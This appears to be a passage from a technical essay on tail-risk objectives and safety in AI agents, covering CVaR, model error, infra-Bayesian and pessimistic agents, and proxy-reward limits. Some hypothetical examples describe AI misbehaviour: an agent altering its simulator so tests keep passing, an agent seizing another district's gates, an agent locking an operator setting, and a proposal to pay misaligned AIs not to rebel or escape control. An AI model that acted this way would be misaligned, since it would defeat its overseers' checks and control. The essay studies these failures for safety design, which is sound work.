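Checking every team quickly becomes impractical, since ten stages with three candidates each give 59,049 possible teams. Shabadi and Alur instead split the risk level alpha among the agents. Suppose alpha is 5%, and the first agent's loss exceeds 3 with probability 4% and the second's with probability 1%. The chance that either loss exceeds 3 is at most 5%, so the team's VaR is at most 3. Their algorithm works through the graph one agent at a time, trying different ways to divide alpha and keeping the best. It can then estimate CVaR by averaging VaR over risk levels below alpha.

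If the two agents in this example fail independently, the exact chance is 4.96%, so adding the probabilities gives a close approximation. If they tend to fail together, the sum overstates the risk. Shabadi and Alur proved that their estimate is close to optimal for large samples when losses are independent, and found in tests that it still worked when losses were moderately correlated. Losses are probably not independent for language models, because a figure invented by one agent becomes part of the next agent's input.

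The experiments used agents trained by reinforcement learning for video-game-like control tasks, with losses for unsafe navigation and unfair use of resources. The algorithm estimated VaR and CVaR closely and identified the best teams. Language models appear only as an illustration, so the results don't show that the method makes language-model workflows safer. The objective also leaves out average performance. It assumes that every path in the graph can complete the task, so a designer who cares how well the task is done would have to measure that separately.

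### What a test has to report

A test of a tail objective should report at least the mean loss, a tail measure with its alpha, the number of episodes and training runs, and how well the agent did its task. Leaving out any one of these can reverse a reader's impression of the agent. SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1 looks safe if the tail measure is left out, and the agents with cost constraints in the network test look excellent if their task performance is left out. A catastrophe rate of 9.0% is more reliable when measured over 10,000 episodes than over 100, and more reliable still if several training runs give similar rates.

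It is useful to report the share of episodes within budget, but the example of the robot with two hazards shows why this should not replace CVaR. Where a single episode could be disastrous, the report should also give the largest loss and the number of episodes tested, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of episodes.

Two baselines would make most of these results easier to interpret. The first is an agent that does nothing, to show whether a safe agent is also useful. The second is the same method with the same amount of training, but with the mean in place of the tail measure. Only two of the tests above, Tetteh and Fleming's and Han and Zhu's, include the second baseline, and in both it did about as well as the tail measure.

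The basic results for OQ-SAC on PointPush1 fit on one line: a mean cost of 20, a CVaR of 204 at the 10% level, and a return of −0.1, from three training runs with 100 test episodes each. That line is enough to show that the agent met its budget on average, went far over it in its worst episodes, and never learned to push the box.

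## What if the agent's model or its measure of harm is wrong?

Every tail measure takes its probabilities from a model and its losses from a formula someone wrote. More data from the same simulator makes an estimate of the tail less noisy, but it won't correct the error if the simulator leaves out a hazard or the formula counts the wrong thing.

### How much model error CVaR covers

In its dual representation, the 5% CVaR is the largest average loss under any distribution that makes no event more than 20 times as likely as the agent's model does. If the true distribution is one of these, the true average loss is at most the CVaR. Minimising CVaR therefore gives the agent some protection against a wrong model as well as against bad luck.

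If no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as the model assumes, limiting the model's 5% CVaR also limits the true average loss, but not the true CVaR. If the designer wants to limit the true 5% CVaR despite the same model error, the two factors of 20 multiply to 400, so the agent has to use a level of 0.25%. Errors at successive steps multiply too. If a disaster requires ten faults in a row and each is 1.5 times as likely as the model assumes, the disaster is about 58 times as likely, which exceeds the factor of 20 that the 5% level covers.

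CVaR protects least against model error when the event is rarest. Suppose the model gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million. At alpha = 5%, CVaR can raise this probability by at most a factor of 20, to one in 50,000. If the true probability is one in a hundred, that is still too low by a factor of 500. The designer would need an alpha of 0.01% to cover the error.

The table shows the highest probability that the opponent in the dual representation can assign to this event. The last row uses a set of distributions described below.

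| Measure | Model's probability is one in a million | Model's probability is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0001% | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.002% | 0 |
| EVaR at 5% | 26% | 0 |
| Worst case | 100% | 0 |
| Model with 1% left open | 1% | 1% |

EVaR and the worst case easily cover the error in the first column, but they do not reflect losses in an event to which the model assigns probability zero. This follows from law invariance, not from coherence, because changing the loss in such an event leaves the distribution of L unchanged.

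Such zeros are easy to create by accident. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the robot's internal state no longer represents the obstacle, its model may predict a clear path. A planner that samples a thousand futures from this model will then find no collisions, so the CVaR it computes will be zero.

One remedy is to keep several models. Rigter distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the environment and shrinks with data, from aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains even with a perfect model. He proposes minimising the CVaR of total loss under a belief over many possible MDPs, which accounts for both. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to the model above and 1% to one in which the catastrophe has a probability of one in a hundred. The average probability of catastrophe is then about one in 10,000,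 and 5% CVaR raises it to one in 500. This is much closer to the truth, but it depends on someone having included the second model.

### Distances that allow new events

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Unlike relative entropy, it lets the opponent move probability onto outcomes the model considers impossible, provided they are not too far from the possible ones.

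Suppose a drainage agent's model gives a 90% chance that the water peaks at 2 metres and a 10% chance that it peaks at 3. If the water reaches the top of a 4-metre barrier, it causes a flood with a loss of 1,000. The model gives the flood zero probability, so the CVaR, EVaR and worst case of the loss are all 0. If the opponent may move the distribution by 0.05 metres on average, it can shift 5% of the probability from 3 metres to 4, which makes the worst average loss 50. With a 5-metre barrier, the probability has to move twice as far, so the flood's probability is at most 2.5% and the worst average loss is 25.

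The result is the largest average loss over a set of distributions, so it is still a coherent risk measure. It isn't law-invariant, since it gives the two barriers different values even though both have a loss of exactly zero under the model. If the true distribution is within the chosen distance of the model's, the true average loss is no higher than the result.

The drawback is that the designer must choose a distance and a radius, and the data may not be enough to determine either. If losses rise steeply with the water level, even a small radius can make the agent very cautious. A distance in metres also covers only unexpected water levels, not an operator switching off the pumps, unless the designer adds that to the outcomes and decides how far it is from normal operation.

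### Sets of probabilities

A blunter method keeps the model with a weight of 99% and lets the opponent choose any distribution for the other 1%. The risk is then

0.99 × E[L] + 0.01 × the largest loss on the designer's list,

where the list includes outcomes the model rules out. This is the weighted average of the mean and the worst case that Chichilnisky used for finitely many states. It covers the one-in-a-hundred catastrophe, but it may not change what the agent does. If every plan could conceivably lead to the worst outcome on the list, the second term is the same for all of them, and the agent ranks them by the mean again.

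A set of probabilities doesn't need a central model. Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probability starts with the highest price a person would pay for each gamble. The prices are coherent, in his sense, exactly when each is the gamble's lowest expected value over the same set of distributions. With gains rewritten as losses, this is the dual representation of a coherent risk measure. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a similar rule from axioms about preferences, including a liking for hedging between bets with unknown odds. A person who satisfies their axioms acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities.

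*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. Restated in losses, the first arm fails with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 20% and 60%. Something unknown, possibly hostile, picks the probabilities again each time. The agent always pulls the second arm, because it fails at most 60% of the time on average.

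The cautious agent gets that guarantee without a prior over the possible probabilities. An agent that averages over them has to choose a prior, and some priors favour the first arm, though a uniform prior would also lead it to the second. The cautious agent also never switches, even if the first arm has done better a thousand times. Never switching is right if an adversary sets the odds, but otherwise the agent misses gains it could get from the first arm.

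### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning with sets like these. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020 for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their models to describe exactly. Each element of a belief is a distribution Q with a scale s and an offset b. In terms of losses, the agent's risk is

the largest value of s × E_Q[L] − b over all elements of the set.

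If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is a coherent risk measure. If the scales are 1 but the offsets vary, the offset is the penalty a(Q) from the dual representation of convex risk measures. Other scales can break translation equivariance, so the family is wider than the coherent or convex risk measures.

The offsets help the agent stay consistent over time. After an observation, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops the branches that didn't happen. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the expected loss in those branches for each distribution in its set. In the earlier reversal example, an agent that had escaped an 8% chance of losing 100 abandoned its plan and gambled. With an infra-Bayesian update, it would still count the expected loss of 80 that the opponent's distribution assigns to the bad state. The certain loss would score 80 + 1 = 81 and the gamble 80 + 2.76 = 82.76, as at the start,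 so the agent would keep to its plan. The final rescaling of the scores doesn't change their order. As with the running total for CVaR, the agent's choice depends on something that can no longer affect its losses.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves what such an agent can learn. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for every action. The actual distribution can be any member of that set and can depend on what has happened so far. A household robot, for example, could have exact probabilities for how objects move but only a set of distributions for how people behave. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set it gives, so the robot can learn a true but incomplete description of its surroundings.

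The agent's average result approaches the best worst-case result that any true hypothesis guarantees. In a problem with finitely many states, the average shortfall per episode shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. This guarantee is useful when the agent can recover from repeated mistakes, but it is weak protection against an irreversible catastrophe, because the agent may still make serious mistakes while it learns and the setting assumes that another episode will follow. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

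Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent and tested it on a slot machine with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The reported figures are consistent with a 1% chance per pull over 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that was either right or wrong. Regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls below that of the best policy for someone who knows which world it is.

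| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, right prior | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior (1%) | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, right prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The last two rows show the downside of the infra-Bayesian agent's caution. Its regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm about 99 times out of 100 in a typical safe world. The Bayesian agent lost about 15 per run to catastrophes on average, assuming no run had more than one. In mostly safe worlds, the extra caution therefore lost more than it saved.

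The experiment had no agent that minimised CVaR, but a rough calculation suggests that one might have avoided the trap even with the wrong prior. Once the agent knows which arm pays more often, it believes that pulling that arm has a 1% × 1% chance of losing 1,000. The 5% CVaR of that pull is 2, compared with 0 for the other arm, so it would choose the other arm. CVaR could still account for the trap because the wrong prior gave the risky world some probability. The infra-Bayesian agent also had the trap among its hypotheses, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a hazard outside them.

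### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to cover unlisted hazards by starting with an enormous class of models. Their agent updates its belief in each model by Bayes' rule. At every step it:

1. takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%;
2. finds the policy with the best worst-case expected reward among those models;
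3. estimates how well a mentor, perhaps a human, would do, using one model of the world and one of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs;
4. lets the mentor act if this estimate beats its own worst case by a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

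1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the initial belief in the true model, and c is the initial belief in a modified version of it divided by w. The modified model is identical until E happens, after which every reward is zero.

The proof depends on this modified model. Until E happens, the original and modified models predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can lower the agent's belief in one relative to the other. If β is high enough, the modified model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. This works even if nobody can describe E or knows that it is bad, as long as the model class contains the modified model.

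The guarantee requires the agent to be extremely pessimistic. If w and c are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models covering all but one part in 100 million of its belief. A long period under the mentor's control could raise w to a half, and the models would then need to cover all but one part in 200,000.

The true model must also be in the class, and the mentor must not cause the catastrophe. The computation is also intractable. The theorem applies to good events too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to try a new cure. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

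### When the measure of harm is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the agent has the right losses but the wrong probabilities. An agent may also be unsure how bad an outcome is, and it can treat that uncertainty in the same way. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) study an agent that infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations. Many reward functions usually fit, so the agent assigns a probability to each. It then chooses the policy that minimises a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of the loss across these functions. The loss under each function is the policy's average loss, so bad luck within an episode doesn't count as risk.

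Suppose a cleaning robot meets an unfamiliar red floor. It assigns a 2% probability to reward functions under which crossing the floor does 50 units of damage. Taking a detour loses the equivalent of 3 units. The mean damage from crossing is 1, so an agent that minimises the mean crosses. The 5% CVaR of crossing is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so a CVaR agent takes the detour. An agent that plans for the worst candidate reward function would take the detour even if the probability were one in a billion.

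Brown and colleagues showed that this problem is a linear program when the number of states is finite, and they solved cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. They tested the method on two small problems, each with 2,000 sampled reward functions.

In one example, a factory decides when to replace machine parts. The cost of leaving an old machine alone is low on average but has a tail that grows with the machine's age. The agent that minimised the mean never replaced anything. The agent that minimised 1% CVaR sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages of ageing and always did so in the fourth. Policies between these two performed slightly worse on average than the first agent's but had a much better tail.

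The second problem was a grid of white and red squares. The only demonstration stayed on white, so it didn't show how bad red was, and it didn't show what to do in one corner. The agent that minimised its mean cost took a short cut through red. An agent that minimised the 5% CVaR of its cost still crossed one red square, because white squares might be costly too and the short cut crossed fewer of them. Changing only the baseline, so that the agent minimised the CVaR of its cost relative to the demonstrator's, made it avoid red completely.

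Both versions had better tail outcomes than two standard methods, but the comparison used the same sampled reward functions that the agents had optimised for, so it couldn't show what happens when the sample omits the person's real preferences. A missing reward function has probability zero and does not affect CVaR, just as a missing event does not. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

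### The theorem on fixed objectives

Marklund and colleagues argue that the list will nearly always be inadequate for a sufficiently capable agent. In their model, a designer gives the agent a proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold V.

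The theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(V‖ε).

Here ε is the average true reward when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. KL(V‖ε) is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The number p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent succeeds in bringing about a specific outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest.

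To see why 1/p appears, suppose the outcomes fall into a billion groups, and the agent will discover that it can reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. The outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest will happen, so the proxy's top-ranked outcome must be good in a large share of the groups. If the value of an outcome in one group reveals nothing about values in the others, each group requires separate information.

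With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, each group takes about 4 bits, so all the groups together take about 4 billion bits. That would fit in 500 megabytes, but a person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so getting all the bits this way would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Ordinary text also contains information about what people value, which makes the figure less daunting. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers, saying that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might need millions or billions of them.

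Simple or random behaviour is assumed, but not proven, to be safe under these conditions because it lacks the competence to do much damage. An untrained humanoid robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might change the world drastically. In the electricity grid example, a capable agent reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The threshold V never exceeds what the best uninformed policy achieves.

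The most doubtful assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in another is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to known clusters of outcomes that share the same reward, but the rewards of different clusters must still be independent. People's values probably have much more structure, and an agent that could learn that structure might need far less information.

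### Does a coherent measure escape the theorem?

The theorem is stated for agents that maximise an expectation, but its proof also covers an agent that minimises the CVaR of its proxy loss. Let m(o) be the best estimate of the true reward of outcome o, given the proxy. The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent of which outcome distributions the agent can reach, so discovering what is reachable doesn't change m. The agent's average true reward is therefore the average of m under the distribution it chooses, whatever rule it uses to choose. This can't exceed the highest average of m among the reachable distributions, and the theorem limits that highest average.

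The argument applies to any rule that depends only on the proxy and the reachable distributions, including when it breaks ties. Such rules include CVaR, EVaR, the worst case and a penalty on proxy catastrophes. They also include CVaR over a list of candidate reward functions, if the designer fixes the list without knowing the environment. The argument does not apply to rules that use demonstrations from the environment where the agent will work, because those demonstrations show which reachable outcomes are good.

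Aversion to tail losses can even strengthen the wrong incentive. Suppose the grid has 10 outages in a normal month and 40 in the worst 5% of months. With looser safety limits, it has 2 in a normal month and 5 in the worst 5%, but one of those outages may be a month-long blackout. Loosening the limits lowers the mean number of outages from 11.5 to about 2.2 and the 5% CVaR from 40 to 5. Both measures improve because the blackout counts as a single outage, but CVaR falls by more, so an agent that minimises CVaR has more to gain from loosening the limits than one that minimises the mean.

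A rule can escape if it refers to the agent's actions as well as their outcomes. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an agent that pays a penalty for moving away from uninformed behaviour. It chooses a distribution over policies to maximise

k × expected proxy reward − KL(chosen distribution‖uninformed distribution),

where k sets how hard the agent optimises. In EVaR, relative entropy limits how far the opponent can move from the agent's model, but here it limits how far the agent can move from a harmless default. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some k above zero for which the agent does better than uninformed behaviour, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't say how large k can safely be, and the improvement may be tiny.

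Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, so the designer doesn't have to supply all the information in advance. Cohen and Hutter's use of a mentor also brings in safe behaviour without anyone having to describe it, but their agent's rewards still have to be right.

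## Is aversion to tail losses rational, and is it safe in an AI agent?

An agent that minimises CVaR breaks the independence axiom, one of the four axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers plan X to plan Y must also prefer "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any third plan Z and any p above zero. The choice matters only if Z doesn't happen, and in that case the agent prefers X.

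In the earlier example, an agent that had escaped a bad state preferred a gamble to a certain loss of 5. Mixing both options with an 8% chance of losing 100 reversed its preference, so CVaR violates independence. Among the common risk measures, only the mean and the entropic measure satisfy this axiom. The mean loss plus a penalty on the probability of catastrophe also satisfies it, because the sum is still an ordinary average. The charge of irrationality therefore applies to CVaR and its relatives, but not to catastrophe penalties of this kind.

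### Can a trader exploit the reversal?

The usual argument for independence is that a trader can lead an agent that violates it into a sure loss. Suppose the agent in the example starts out committed to the gamble, and a trader offers to replace it with the certain loss for a fee of 1. The agent accepts, because its CVaR falls from 82.76 to 82. If it then reaches the good state, the trader offers the gamble back for another 1, and the agent accepts because 4 is less than 5. It ends up with the gamble it started with, but has paid 1 in the bad state or 2 in the good state. Refusing both trades would have left it better off in every outcome.

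Most people are unlikely to meet a trader like this, but a widely used AI agent is more likely to, because anyone with a copy can test it for reversals in private.

One reply is that the agent should plan ahead. If it foresees that it will buy the gamble back, it refuses the first trade and pays nothing. But this leaves it with a plan that scores 82.76 when it would prefer one that scores 81, so it would pay up to 1.76 to remove its own later choice. An AI agent could do this by locking a setting that its operator may need to change.

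The other reply is that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. It pays the first fee, refuses the second trade, and scores 82. A person might need willpower to do this, but a program needs only the running total described earlier. This is still odd, because a fresh copy of the agent, started in the good state without the running total, would take the gamble. The sure-loss argument is therefore a good reason not to let an agent recalculate CVaR at every step, but a much weaker reason not to use CVaR once to choose a whole plan.

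### The Allais choices

People often break independence too. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Bet | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that most people prefer A to B and D to C. A and B pay the same in the first column, and so do C and D. The two choices are identical in the remaining columns, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes can therefore produce the preferences most people have.

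Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: reject expected utility, call the popular choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes, for example by counting the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million. Redescription can rescue expected utility, but if we allow it too freely, hardly any pattern of choices would count against the theory.

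The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, takes the first course. She argues that a rational agent may care about "global" properties of an action, such as its worst possible outcome. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, orders the outcomes from the worst, x_0, to the best, x_n, and scores a bet as

u(x_0) + the sum over i from 1 to n of r(P_i) × (u(x_i) − u(x_{i−1})),

where P_i is the probability of getting at least x_i. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that it may not get.

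Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², A scores 1 and B scores 0.990, while C scores 0.012 and D scores 0.020. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C, which are the popular choices.

CVaR fits the same formula. For 5% CVaR, utility is linear in money and r(p) is zero up to p = 95%, then rises linearly to 1. Other spectral measures also have linear utility, with a different r. An agent that gives half the weight to the mean and half to 1% CVaR values the four bets at $1 million, $695,000, $55,000 and $250,000, so it makes the Allais choices too. Anyone who thinks those choices are reasonable cannot consistently call this agent irrational merely because it breaks independence.

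The popularity of these choices may not show that they are rational. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, observes that a mismatch between the theory and what people do may have no bearing on what they should do. People also break axioms that nearly every rival theory keeps. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all the axioms together and analysed each subject separately. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from ordering (having complete and transitive preferences) or from monotonicity. An agent that copied human choices would copy these mistakes too.

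### Small stakes and large stakes

Expected utility can also describe caution if utility is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. It differs from a coherent measure in how it responds to changes in the stakes.

Many people would refuse a fair coin toss that loses $100 or gains $110. An agent with the exponential utility function −exp(−θW), where W is its wealth in dollars, refuses it if θ is above about 0.0009. But then the agent must also refuse any fair coin toss that could lose more than about $760, even if winning pays a trillion dollars. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved a general theorem of this kind for concave utility. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as strong evidence that concave utility can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

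A coherent measure avoids the absurdity. An agent that gives 90% of the weight to the mean and 10% to 5% CVaR puts a weight of 55% on losing the coin toss, so it refuses to risk losing $100 to win $110. When the possible loss is $1,000, it accepts if the possible gain is above about $1,220. Because the measure is positively homogeneous, multiplying all the stakes by ten never changes how the agent ranks gambles.

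For some safety purposes, though, a designer wants the ranking to change as the stakes grow. An agent might need to be nearly risk-neutral about small sums to be useful, but extremely cautious about enormous ones, and no coherent measure allows this combination.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) builds a safety proposal on that difference. It concerns misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such an AI might try to escape human control because it has little to lose. Developers could change that by paying it. But if the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer.

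The proposal is to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−θw),

where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. It is the exponential utility behind the entropic risk measure, applied to the agent's own gains and losses.

With θ = 0.01 per dollar, a 50% chance of unlimited wealth has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of x dollars, and that it gets nothing otherwise. It cooperates if

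0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds once x is about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

A coherent measure would not have this effect. Both options have a large chance of leaving the AI with nothing, so their 5% CVaRs are the same. If the AI also gives some weight to the mean, the offer has to be about 98% of what a successful rebellion would bring. Aversion to tail losses and aversion to large gambles for more resources are therefore quite different traits, though people call both risk aversion.

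Forethought gives several reasons for choosing this function. Utility has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to outweigh a better chance of being paid. The AI's choices don't depend on its present wealth, so it doesn't take more risk as it gets richer, and a trainer can check its choices without knowing how rich it thinks it is. The function also satisfies the four axioms, which protects the AI from the trader above, whereas risk-weighted utility does not.

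Designers still need to choose the degree of aversion carefully. With θ = 0.1, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10 to a 51% chance of the $394. With θ = 0.000001, it is nearly neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but the offer needed to prevent rebellion rises to about $3.94 million.

Risk aversion about its own pay doesn't make an AI care about harm to others. An AI with this utility function and no other values would poison a river for a well-guaranteed $400, unless it expected to lose its pay as a result. A catastrophe penalty concerns harm to others, so an agent could have the penalty without the risk aversion, or the reverse. A developer who wanted both would have to make the AI's pay depend on the harm it causes, or train it to value avoiding harm.

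### Threats, refusals and the limits of payment

The scheme fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to succeed in a rebellion than to be paid. If it puts the chance of successful rebellion at 60% and the chance of payment at 51%, no offer is enough. Forethought accepts this and hopes that weaker AIs, working for pay, will help to align the stronger ones. It is also unclear whether risk aversion trained on small gambles would persist when an AI has a real chance of taking power. In the initial experiments that Forethought cites, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones, but a real opportunity to escape is harder to test than a question about astronomical sums.

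Outsiders could also make offers. Forethought replies that AIs will trust them less, since a stranger's offer might be a test and the stranger might not pay. If the AI thinks the outsider's promise has a 50% chance of being kept and the developer's promise of $394 has a 51% chance, it will prefer the developer's offer even if the outsider promises the whole universe.

Threats are harder to deal with. Critics of the proposal imagine an adversary who threatens to take everything the AI has unless it helps in secret. The proposal's reply is that the developer can watch the AI more closely than an adversary can, stop its pay, and build a record of keeping its word. The AI should therefore think it is more likely to end up with nothing if it gives in than if it refuses.

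That is a good answer if having nothing is the worst that can happen to the AI, but it is much less convincing if the AI also cares about far worse outcomes. Suppose one such outcome is equivalent to losing $2,000 that it doesn't have. With θ = 0.01, its utility is about −485 million, while no amount of wealth can raise utility above 1. The AI would give up any salary to lower the chance of that outcome by about two in a billion, so an adversary's threat would need very little credibility to influence it. The authors suggest paying the AI extra for evidence of threats, but this helps only if it can spend the money in a way that offsets the harm.

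Forethought uses the same kind of offsetting to answer a related worry, that an AI averse to catastrophes might take over to prevent them. In its example, an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red ones will appear. A successful rebellion would prevent this. Cooperating may instead earn the AI a $394 salary, which would buy 394 blue paperclips and partly compensate for the red ones. Rebellion succeeds half the time, so it leaves a 10% chance of an uncompensated catastrophe. Cooperation leaves a 9.8% chance of an uncompensated catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a compensated one. The AI cooperates because its exponential utility function makes a compensated catastrophe only about 2% as bad as an uncompensated one.

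The margin in this example is tiny, but doubling the salary makes it comfortable. The result depends more on the assumption that money helps after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe also destroyed the AI's savings or left it nothing useful to buy, cooperating would carry a 20% chance of uncompensated catastrophe, and the AI would rebel.

The same arithmetic determines which instructions such an AI will refuse. If it is 90% sure it can spend its pay during a catastrophe, it will accept an instruction that makes catastrophe about ten times as likely. It would need to be 99.9% sure to accept one that raises a very small risk by a factor of 1,000. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to cause human extinction to rule out a tiny chance of a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with unrestricted welfare maximisation, and favours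 AIs that follow instructions within fixed limits.

### How a catastrophe penalty could misfire

An agent whose objective penalises harm to others can go wrong in similar ways. For example, a hypothetical drainage agent has three options. Its objective measures harm as the probability of a catastrophic flood, with a penalty weight λ of 10,000.

| Action | Ordinary loss | Total chance of a flood | Chance that the agent causes one |
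|---|---|---|---|
| Leave its gates alone | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Adjust its gates | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Also seize the next district's gates | 5 | 0.2% | 0.15% |

If the penalty covers every flood, the three options score 200, 51 and 25, so the agent seizes the gates. It does this because having more power reduces the risk, and a higher λ strengthens the incentive. If the penalty covers only floods that the agent causes, compared with doing nothing, the scores are 0, 11 and 20. The agent then leaves its gates alone, even though this makes a flood four times as likely as adjusting them would.

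The functional is a probability in both cases, but the agent's behaviour changes with the default against which it measures harm. Suppose the default is instead the operators' usual practice of adjusting the gates, and the agent is penalised for raising total risk above the level under that practice but not rewarded for lowering it further. The scores become 150, 1 and 5, and the agent adjusts its gates. This works only if usual practice is acceptable and the designer can describe it. Doing nothing, for example, is a poor default for a car travelling at speed.

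A limit on the total chance of a flood can also help. If the limit is 1%, adjusting the gates is the cheapest option that qualifies, but if it is 0.3%, only seizing them does. If no action meets the limit, the agent cannot act unless it has a fallback, such as deferring to a mentor, as the pessimistic agents described earlier do.

When tiny probabilities dominate the agent's decisions, by contrast, the cause is the functional. A penalty on probability alone is safer in this respect. In the drainage example, which uses such a penalty, a one-in-a-billion chance of a flood adds only 0.00001 to the score. If the penalty is instead the expected severity of the harm, with no upper limit, someone can invent a harm severe enough to outweigh everything else in the agent's objective. As described earlier, EVaR and Chichilnisky's criterion let tiny probabilities dominate even when severity is limited.

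### Agents that must avoid ruin

An agent can become cautious or reckless even if its objective has no term for risk. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that maximise total reward but must stop when their budget runs out. Their example is an assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill, where the user ends the conversation if that goodwill reaches zero.

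| Answer | Possible effects on goodwill | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 |
| Moderate | +10 with probability 90%, −20 with probability 10% | 7 |
| Very detailed | +10 with probability 95%, −100 with probability 5% | 4.5 |

When goodwill is high, the assistant gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average reward. When goodwill is low and many rounds remain, it makes the safer choice of asking for more detail, because it would lose all later rewards if the conversation ended early.

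The agent becomes reckless near the end. With one round and 10 units of goodwill left, it can't lose more than 10, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9. It chooses the very detailed answer, the only one that can do serious harm. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million changes nothing, because the agent still loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward a safe alternative instead, which requires an action that can't lead to the bad outcome.

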